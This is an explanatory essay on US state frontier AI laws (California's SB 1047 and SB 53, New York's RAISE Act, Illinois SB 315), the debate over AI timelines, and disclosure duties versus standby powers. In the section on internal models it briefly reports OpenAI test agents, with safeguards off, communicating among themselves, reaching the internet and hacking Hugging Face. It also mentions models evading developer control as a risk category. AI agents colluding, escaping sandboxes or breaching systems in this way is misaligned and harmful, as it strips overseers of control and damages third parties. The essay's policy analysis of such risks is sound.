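# AI regulation meant to work whether powerful AI comes soon or late: transparency duties and conditional triggers

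## The disagreement over when powerful AI will arrive, and how it reached lawmakers

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating. California enacted the first such law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar ones. Experts disagree by decades about when AI will be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and legislators in all three states had to decide how much to require of AI companies while that question was still open.

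People who work on AI call forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive "timelines". People with short timelines expect AI to be able to do most expert work within a few years, while those with long timelines expect this to take a decade or more.

### How far apart the forecasts are

An individual forecaster's estimate can change a lot in a few months. Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have put superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, he estimated 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Much of the reason was progress in mathematics, where AI systems had gone in about three years from unreliable four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous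 open questions in the subject. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics these systems do best, where the problem has clear limits and persistence helps. He also cites METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as in the previous year.

The mechanism Patel has in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input. Readers objected, including one who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds them back in ordinary jobs, but he did not withdraw the forecast.

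Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) appeared on 27 November, three days after that reply. It is a conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before it. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a burst of accelerating progress produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 percent, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automated during 2027.

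Most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil is about one feedback loop. Even if the world's stock of chips stayed fixed, better AI might find ways to use those chips more efficiently, which would yield better AI, and so on, until ten years of progress fit into six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give it more than a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a good deal, including that a one-in-five chance is reason enough to need a plan.

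Erdil's forecast is long only by the standards of late 2026. Patel's 2025 interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu opened with a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at almost all mental work. It may not be quite the same target as full automation, but the longer forecasts have clearly shortened too.

People can argue for or against regulation whether they expect powerful AI soon or late. Short timelines support strong measures now. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He wants developers to pause frontier progress until their security and safety work catches up, as Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).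 Opponents of legislation can also cite short timelines, arguing that a rule written for this year's models will work badly for next year's. Long timelines are the usual argument for waiting, since a duty imposed now costs money now and applies to models that may never hurt anyone; Erdil thinks it too early to pause. But someone who expects powerful AI in 2045 could favor starting early because there is time to build a competent regulator.

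### Terms in the laws

Statutes need a measurable quantity, and American legislators have mostly chosen training compute. This is the number of operations, such as single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. The most common figure is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a computing cluster as a set of machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running constantly at that minimum speed would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach 10^26.

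The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts operations used in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations at first and another 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning is therefore a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

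A trigger is a stated condition that activates a legal duty or power. For example, a company that trains frontier models becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A standby authority is a power that legislators enact in advance for use only after a trigger occurs or an official makes a finding. For instance, a legislature might let a regulator order a model offline only after finding that the model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon.

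### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the bill that brought the dispute to California's governor. The state Assembly and Senate passed it on 28 and 29 August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of them.

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure, and build the capability for a "full shutdown", meaning a prompt halt to the training run and to every copy the developer controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples were a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties,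 and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or crimes by a loosely supervised model, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

From 2026, the bill would have required an independent auditor to examine each developer's compliance every year and a senior executive to sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of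 Frontier Models to approve regulations updating the thresholds.

None of this amounted to licensing, because no official had to approve a model in advance. But the ban on unreasonably risky releases made developers legally responsible for judging a danger that half the field thought was years away. If powerful AI was coming soon, that was the point of the bill, but if it was far off, the requirement burdened developers with no benefit yet.

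Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's trigger, arguing that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. Smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous", he argued, so a law covering only the most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where and how a system was used, and so imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules that could adapt to a technology "still in its infancy".

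The bill was less rigid on that last point than the message implied. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year. But it could not have replaced compute with another measure, so the complaint about size still held.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly over the timeline question, saying the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of where the technology was heading. But he did not side with the people who thought the danger remote. He wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

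It also decided the matter for some people outside government. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on the federal AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047 although he suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks. He explains in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that he lacked confidence in the timing and nature of the threat, and that he requires more confidence for policy that imposes real costs than for personal decisions. He had said publicly that he would change his mind if models could reflect, catch their own mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI's o1 model convinced him that this had happened, and a year later he supported SB 53. He had come to accept that one particular kind of risk was near, though he still guessed that truly transformative systems would arrive between 2029 and 2035, with wide uncertainty.

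### From the working group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help the state work out its approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their working group circulated a draft report in March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June.

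That document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), took no position on any bill. It reported that some experts thought AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems were "decades away", while others believed these risks could cause society-wide harm within a few months. Scams, non-consensual sexual images, bias and privacy violations were not part of this dispute, since there was already clear evidence of them. Bommasani and colleagues did not choose a forecast for the contested risks, and recommended policies that would produce better evidence.

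They also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and its o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. In May, Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Developers had also begun to make models more capable by using more computing power when the models run, as well as in training. A threshold that counts only training compute misses that gain, which strengthens Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. Much of this evidence came from the companies, which had published it voluntarily and could have stopped doing so.

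Congress, meanwhile, was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was part of President Trump's budget bill. The California Governor's Office released the working group's findings in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) as a reply to the proposal. Within weeks, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

Soon afterwards, on 9 July 2025, Wiener expanded his smaller bill SB 53, which already protected whistleblowers at AI companies and proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Citing the working group, he added requirements that the largest developers disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The working group's three leaders endorsed it as a step towards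 their principle of "trust but verify" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

SB 53, which Newsom signed, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the bill he had vetoed. His argument that small models can be dangerous applies to both, and the California Legislature partly conceded it in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But an imperfect threshold does less damage in SB 53 because crossing it triggers lighter duties. Companies must publish and report, and the law contains no ban on release, shutdown requirement or compulsory annual audit.

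New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act while complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers (Davis Polk, 2026).

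Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Dougherty, in an article of the same title (2026), describes it as modeled on the California and New York laws and as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal rules. Illinois went further than either state by requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), which restores a part of SB 1047 that California had dropped.

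Three states have now passed laws of this type, with support from people whose forecasts differ widely. It is less clear whether Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, would each have good reason to accept the same statute. Even if they did, their disagreement might resume when somebody proposed a stronger duty and had to say when it should begin.

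## What makes a policy sensible under both short and long timelines

A statute that Kokotajlo and Erdil could both accept would have to be timeline-robust, meaning worth having whether powerful AI comes soon or late. A policy is timeline-robust if it does better in expectation than the alternatives over a wide range of probabilities that powerful AI comes soon. People whose forecasts fall inside that range can all support it without settling who is right. A stricter definition, requiring that no alternative do better under either forecast, is less useful because hardly any policy meets it. Every legal duty imposes some burden, which a legislator certain that powerful AI was decades away could avoid by waiting.

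Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI's effects to unfold gradually, use a similar test in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They want policymakers to prefer measures that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

### Compromise, precaution and waiting

A compromise that split the difference between the two camps' forecasts would suit neither. Suppose a legislature enacted licensing, which bars developers from training or releasing a model without prior government approval. If the rule began in 2033, about midway between Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 and Erdil's of 2040, it would come six years too late if Kokotajlo is right and seven years too early if Erdil is right.

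People with very different forecasts can agree on policy without that kind of bargain. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can, ran from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Without changing their forecasts, all of them wanted mandatory disclosure of safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

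Some of that agreement came from a shared view of the near future, since they also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo now thinks AI research will more likely than not be fully automated during 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor still believe that human and organizational change will set the pace (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*), but they also want more evidence about recursive self-improvement. Their forecasts now differ more from Kokotajlo's, but all three still want better evidence.

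*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the strictest form of precaution, which prohibits any activity that might endanger the public until the person proposing it proves it safe. If powerful AI is decades away, such a rule holds back useful technology for all that time. Milder forms, such as the European Union's, weigh the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating, and can lead to much the same policies as robustness does.

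Waiting does no harm if powerful AI comes late, but it works only if the government will have time to act once the evidence is clear. It therefore depends on a single forecast, just as immediate licensing does. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) rejects "passive waiting for certainty" for this reason.

### Four conditions

A robust policy should impose little burden if powerful AI comes late and give real protection if it comes soon. These goals conflict. A law requiring developers to file a one-page notice would burden them very little but be nearly useless. A ban on training would protect people from new models, but it would impose an enormous burden even if the danger were far off.

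The policy should also take a long time to build, since otherwise there is no reason to start early. Suppose a government needs three years to staff a competent testing office, and convincing evidence of danger would appear only one year before the office is needed. If the government waited for that evidence, the office would open two years late. If it could open the office in three months, waiting would do no harm. But long lead times limit what preparation can achieve if powerful AI comes very soon. An office that takes three years to staff would be no help in 2027 if work on it began in December 2026. Disclosure duties are quicker to put in place. The RAISE Act takes effect about a year after Hochul signed it.

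Finally, a government should be able to undo the policy if it proves mistaken. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to deal with home taping. The personal computer made the Act largely obsolete almost at once. Repeal is hard because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023, by their count), so a badly designed federal disclosure law could last for years. The difficulty of repeal is also one of their reasons for opposing the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

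The effects of inaction can be irreversible too. Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if advanced hardware spreads, algorithms improve or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when that point is near, and recommends acting early, while preserving that ability requires relatively little sacrifice.

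### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to show how the conditions interact. They represent losses to society, on a scale where 100 is the loss from doing nothing if powerful AI comes soon.

| Policy | Loss if AI comes soon | Loss if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 | 0 |
| Disclosure duties plus standby powers | 40 | 2 |
| Licensing now | 20 | 30 |

Let *p* be the probability that powerful AI comes soon. The expected loss from each policy is its loss in each case, weighted by how likely that case is:

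- Waiting: 100*p*
- Disclosure plus standby powers: 40*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 38*p*
- Licensing: 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 10*p*

If waiting and licensing were the only choices, licensing would be the better one when the chance of an early breakthrough is above about 27 percent. Erdil puts that chance at 20 percent, so he would wait, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent and would choose licensing.

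The middle policy has a lower expected loss than waiting when 2 + 38*p* is less than 100*p*, which is true for any *p* above about 3 percent. It has a lower expected loss than licensing when 2 + 38*p* is less than 30 − 10*p*, which is true for any *p* below about 58 percent. At Erdil's 20 percent, the expected losses are 20 for waiting, 9.6 for the middle policy and 28 for licensing. At Kokotajlo's 55 percent, they are 55, 22.9 and 24.5. Both can therefore support the middle policy, though Kokotajlo should prefer licensing if his estimate rises above about 58 percent.

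Suppose the middle policy works less well, because companies disclose little or officials are slow to use their powers, and the loss if AI comes soon is 70 instead of 40. The policy then beats the alternatives only if the probability that AI comes soon is between about 6 and 36 percent. Erdil still prefers it, but Kokotajlo would do much better with licensing. Whether the two can agree therefore depends on both their forecasts and how well the law works.

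Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on estimates of AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI risk have neither comparable past cases nor known rules to work from. Their estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and it is uncertain even whether a policy would help or harm.

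One reply is to drop the probabilities and compare regret, meaning how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Waiting has a worst-case regret of 80, licensing 30 and the middle policy 20, so the middle policy is again the safest. In the weaker version of the middle policy, worst-case regret rises to 50 and licensing becomes the safest choice. The middle policy's advantage therefore depends on its strength, with or without a forecast.

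The losses are open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society more exposed when safeguards fail. If licensing's loss in the "soon" case were 50, the middle policy would beat it under every forecast. The zero loss for waiting is also generous, because even a slow transition could bring serious harm early. Businesses may take decades to adopt AI, but attackers can misuse it much faster, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out.

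### The evidence dilemma

The California working group reached its recommendations by thinking about evidence rather than expected losses. Bommasani and colleagues took the "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence and AI capabilities suddenly jump, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

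Policymakers can ease the dilemma by producing more evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend public transparency, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful events. These measures can be justified with less proof of danger because they help even if the danger turns out to be small.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of tobacco that transparency alone is insufficient and that outsiders need to verify what companies publish. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but the companies spent years encouraging doubt. The first federal warning label, a single line, came in 1966. Waiting for evidence is a poor strategy when the people who hold it profit from delay. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of similar motives.

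Their account of the internet is more debatable. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but left the underlying weaknesses in place until they were too deeply embedded to remove easily. Winter and Bullock draw the opposite lesson from the internet, arguing that the US government's hands-off approach in the early years holds up better than its attempts to anticipate home taping. These judgments are compatible if the government was right to leave online commerce alone and wrong to neglect security, but nobody could be sure of that distinction at the time.

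Someone must also decide how much evidence is enough to justify stronger rules, and the dispute over timelines may return at that point.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's essay, published on 20 April 2026, is the fullest argument for preparing to regulate before deciding whether to. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if regulation becomes necessary. Their measures include reporting and transparency duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft, and hiring.

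*Transformative AI may arrive within ten years.* Transformative AI here means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They do not try to prove this premise, but it is modest enough that Erdil, who sees a 50% chance of full automation by 2040, could accept it. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and says that even a small chance is enough for the argument.

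Nobody knows what powerful AI systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring or how best to govern them. The spread of expert forecasts supports this. This uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules now, but it also complicates disclosure duties, because a legislature that does not know what the danger will look like may ask companies for the wrong information.

*A technology this powerful, with military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.* Winter and Bullock compare it to nuclear weapons, which nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. The comparison supports some kind of oversight but does little to show whether that should be testing, liability, licensing or a government takeover.

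Building the capacity to govern AI takes years, so governments cannot wait to start. Winter and Bullock point out that hiring is hard because private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude and official recruitment is slow. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, with roughly ten times the funding of its US counterpart, gets far less than they think is rational.

The published essay and LawAI's announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026), both list these four premises. A preview page for Winter and Bullock's essay listed a fifth, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Without that premise, pessimists can accept the argument for building capacity. But the essay's case against stricter rules still relies on a similar idea, because Winter and Bullock prefer to assume that new technologies usually do more good than harm. Someone who accepts the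 four premises but doubts that assumption could reasonably want both more capacity and strict rules now.

### Whether the costs are negligible

Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government dropped after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Companies that commented on the proposal asked for changes but did not object to its basic idea. State transparency laws also mostly require documents that the leading developers were already publishing. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach".

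Other support comes from people with a stake in the question. Anthropic, responding to the working group's draft, said that thoughtful transparency can be "low-cost, high-impact". Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with Winter and Bullock in *Import AI 456* that the cost of their program is modest. These statements are good evidence that a large developer can bear the paperwork, but a company may also favor a rule because its competitors would find it harder to meet.

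The public cost is larger. The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that the stakes justify even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. But legislators who spend scarce political capital on disclosure have less left for other measures. The same reasoning about stakes could justify licensing, unless licensing slows innovation a great deal and these measures hardly slow it at all, so Winter and Bullock's case depends heavily on that difference.

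The burden of standby powers is harder to estimate than that of disclosure. They involve little paperwork while unused, but a developer has to consider the chance that an official will use them too early or for the wrong reasons. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators who are given a power may look for reasons to use it, and they rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers. In their view, the government used powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries against a domestic company over a contract negotiation in the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic.

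So the information-gathering measures are the ones that most clearly cost little, but they may not protect people much by themselves. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". In the illustrative calculation, most of the protection would probably have to come from the standby powers. If those raised the middle policy's cost in the "late" case from 2 to 10, it would beat both alternatives only for people who put the chance of powerful AI coming soon between about 14 and 50 percent. Many people could still agree on it, but Kokotajlo would no longer be among them.

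### Whether early preparation fits the later problem

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (March 2025), doubts that governments can prepare in detail for superintelligence. He expects a period, probably of years, between the widespread use of human-level AI and anything far beyond it. Until then, he argues, policymakers won't understand the technology well enough to write sensible rules for superintelligence, or have the public attention to pass them. He writes that much of today's work on such rules is "bound to miss the point".

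SB 1047 supports his doubt on a smaller scale. Winter and Bullock note that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek undercut the bill's $100 million cost threshold with a leading model. The final training run for that model's base had apparently cost less than $6 million. If a legal definition can become outdated that fast, a detailed law for superintelligence has little chance of lasting.

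Leicht still supports general preparation. He worries that mass unemployment, international rivalry and overwhelmed institutions will make good policy nearly impossible when it matters most, so he wants governments to get better at understanding AI beforehand. This fits with Winter and Bullock's emphasis on expertise and information. Staff who know how to test models will still be useful when the models change, as will secure channels for reporting problems. Fixed thresholds and lists of dangerous capabilities are more likely to need replacing. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update these definitions, which makes the law more adaptable but gives unelected officials more control over whom it covers.

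Leicht's advice to leave the specific rules until later assumes there will be time to write them. He says his argument does not apply to people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, as Kokotajlo does. If Kokotajlo is right, a legislature could not wait for human-level AI before drafting rules, and a rough legal power enacted now would be better than a well-designed one that came too late.

### Whether to plan mainly for short timelines

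People who think short timelines are unlikely still have reason to plan for them, because work that only matters if AI comes late can often be done later, while work for the next two years has to happen now. In the illustrative example, with a 20 percent chance of "soon", the middle policy also has an expected loss of 9.6, of which 8 comes from the "soon" case. Cutting the loss in that case from 40 to 30 would reduce the expected loss by 2, while eliminating the policy's entire loss in the "late" case would reduce it by only 1.6. Somebody who is 80 percent confident in long timelines should therefore still care most about how the law performs if AI comes soon.

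This is a limited guide to spending money and effort. Regulators need years to gain experience, auditors need training, and governments negotiate international agreements slowly, so this work cannot be left to the last moment. A law justified by predictions of a crisis in 2027 could also lose support in 2029 if the crisis has not come. And if Barnett is right, the spread of hardware and better algorithms could leave governments unable to restrain AI even on a long timeline, however skilled their regulators have become.

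## Disclosure duties: what California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish

The laws in California, New York and Illinois consist mostly of disclosure duties, which require a company to publish information or give it to the government, but not to meet a standard set by the state. For example, suppose a new model might help somebody make a dangerous virus. A disclosure duty would require the developer to publish how it tests for that ability and what it found, but the developer could release the model whatever the result. A safety standard would prohibit the release if the model gave too much help. An audit duty would require the developer to hire an outsider to check its work, and licensing would require it to wait for an official's approval.

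SB 1047 centered on a safety standard that banned unreasonably risky releases. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The March 2026 amendments dropped that ban.

### Who has to comply with SB 53

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, so its duties begin before there is a product. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

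Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and let its safety staff speak to the authorities. Large developers must also publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, send the state confidential summaries about internal use, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

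Revenue is an imperfect way to divide large developers from smaller ones. An independent laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors but has no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a risk assessment. People who expect powerful AI soon should worry about this, because a laboratory aiming straight for superintelligence might not sell products. To people who expect it later, the lighter rules for smaller developers look more like sensible protection for start-ups. SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing breaks the law but risks no fine under it.

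Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
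- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes job losses and thousands of small frauds that add up to billions of dollars, so developers do not have to assess them. It might also exclude a gang's use of a model to shut down hospitals if gang members closely supervised every step. These limits keep the paperwork small, but a developer can comply fully and still publish nothing about many of the harms that people expect from AI.

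### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics for it. Four concern the models: how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside evaluators. The other six concern the company's own practices:

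- following national and international standards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure staff carry out the framework
- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, but the approach can be minimal. For example, a company that hardly uses outside evaluators can comply by describing that limited use. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a company makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

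The requirement to publish frameworks is the most widespread part of these laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus on it and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The California Legislature made publication compulsory because it found voluntary reporting too inconsistent to rely on.

Developers must publish the transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card, the long technical document that many developers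 already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. The developer's framework explains when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

For people who expect powerful AI to come late, the disclosure duty mostly standardizes existing paperwork. It gives people who expect powerful AI soon regular evidence of what the newest models can do, but that evidence may arrive on the day of release, too late for anyone outside the company to object before then.

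Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not assign anyone to check whether the redactions were necessary.

### Models that never leave the company

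The transparency report covers only models that a developer makes available to others. A company could use a more powerful model in its own research for a year without publishing a report on it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, worked together to get onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

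SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who specifically need the information.

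For Kokotajlo, this may be the most valuable disclosure in the law. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, they will do it inside the companies first, and a public report might come months later. Someone like Erdil would also have little reason to object, since companies only have to summarize assessments they have already made.

That is also a weakness, because a company that rarely assesses its internal models has little to send. The framework limits this problem somewhat, since it must describe how the company assesses internal risks and the company must follow it. The summaries are also confidential, so researchers and journalists cannot see them, and the summaries' value depends on whether a few emergency officials understand them and act.

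Those officials may also struggle to get help. SB 53 expressly lets them share incident and whistleblower reports with other parts of government, but has no similar clause for the internal-use summaries. New York's law lets officials share the summaries. Narayan suggests that states could exchange them securely on a platform that financial regulators already use.

### Holding companies to their own promises

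SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If a developer promises to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons and then skips the test, the Attorney General can sue. The company, rather than the state, decides how much risk is acceptable.

This arrangement spares legislators from setting safety levels for a technology they do not yet understand. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. It also suits people who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that can automate AI research until its security can stop a foreign government from stealing it. The promise would already have legal force if such a model arrived in 2027, and would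 have placed almost no burden on the company in the meantime if the model did not arrive until 2045.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A commitment to run a particular test is easier to break than a commitment to "consider appropriate safeguards", and the breach is easier to prove in court. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits might therefore replace specific commitments with vague ones, and the public would learn less than it did when frameworks were voluntary.

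The enforceable sections of SB 53 let a court decide whether a company followed its framework, published the required documents and told the truth, but not whether it was careful enough. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reads the law more generously, saying the catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". The statute does not support this, because it mentions "due care" only in the findings, where the Legislature observes that safety will partly depend on it. SB 53 does leave any existing right to sue over negligence in place.

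SB 53 penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek them. The law itself doesn't let the Attorney General stop a release. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so the fine is a weak deterrent if the company expects to gain a lot by breaking its framework, though a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine.

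### A weak framework, or a change just before release

Suppose a large developer's framework treats a model as dangerous only if it gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon in nine attempts out of ten. The company's own staff test a model over two days, and it succeeds in seven attempts out of ten. The company releases it with no safeguard except a clause in the terms of use.

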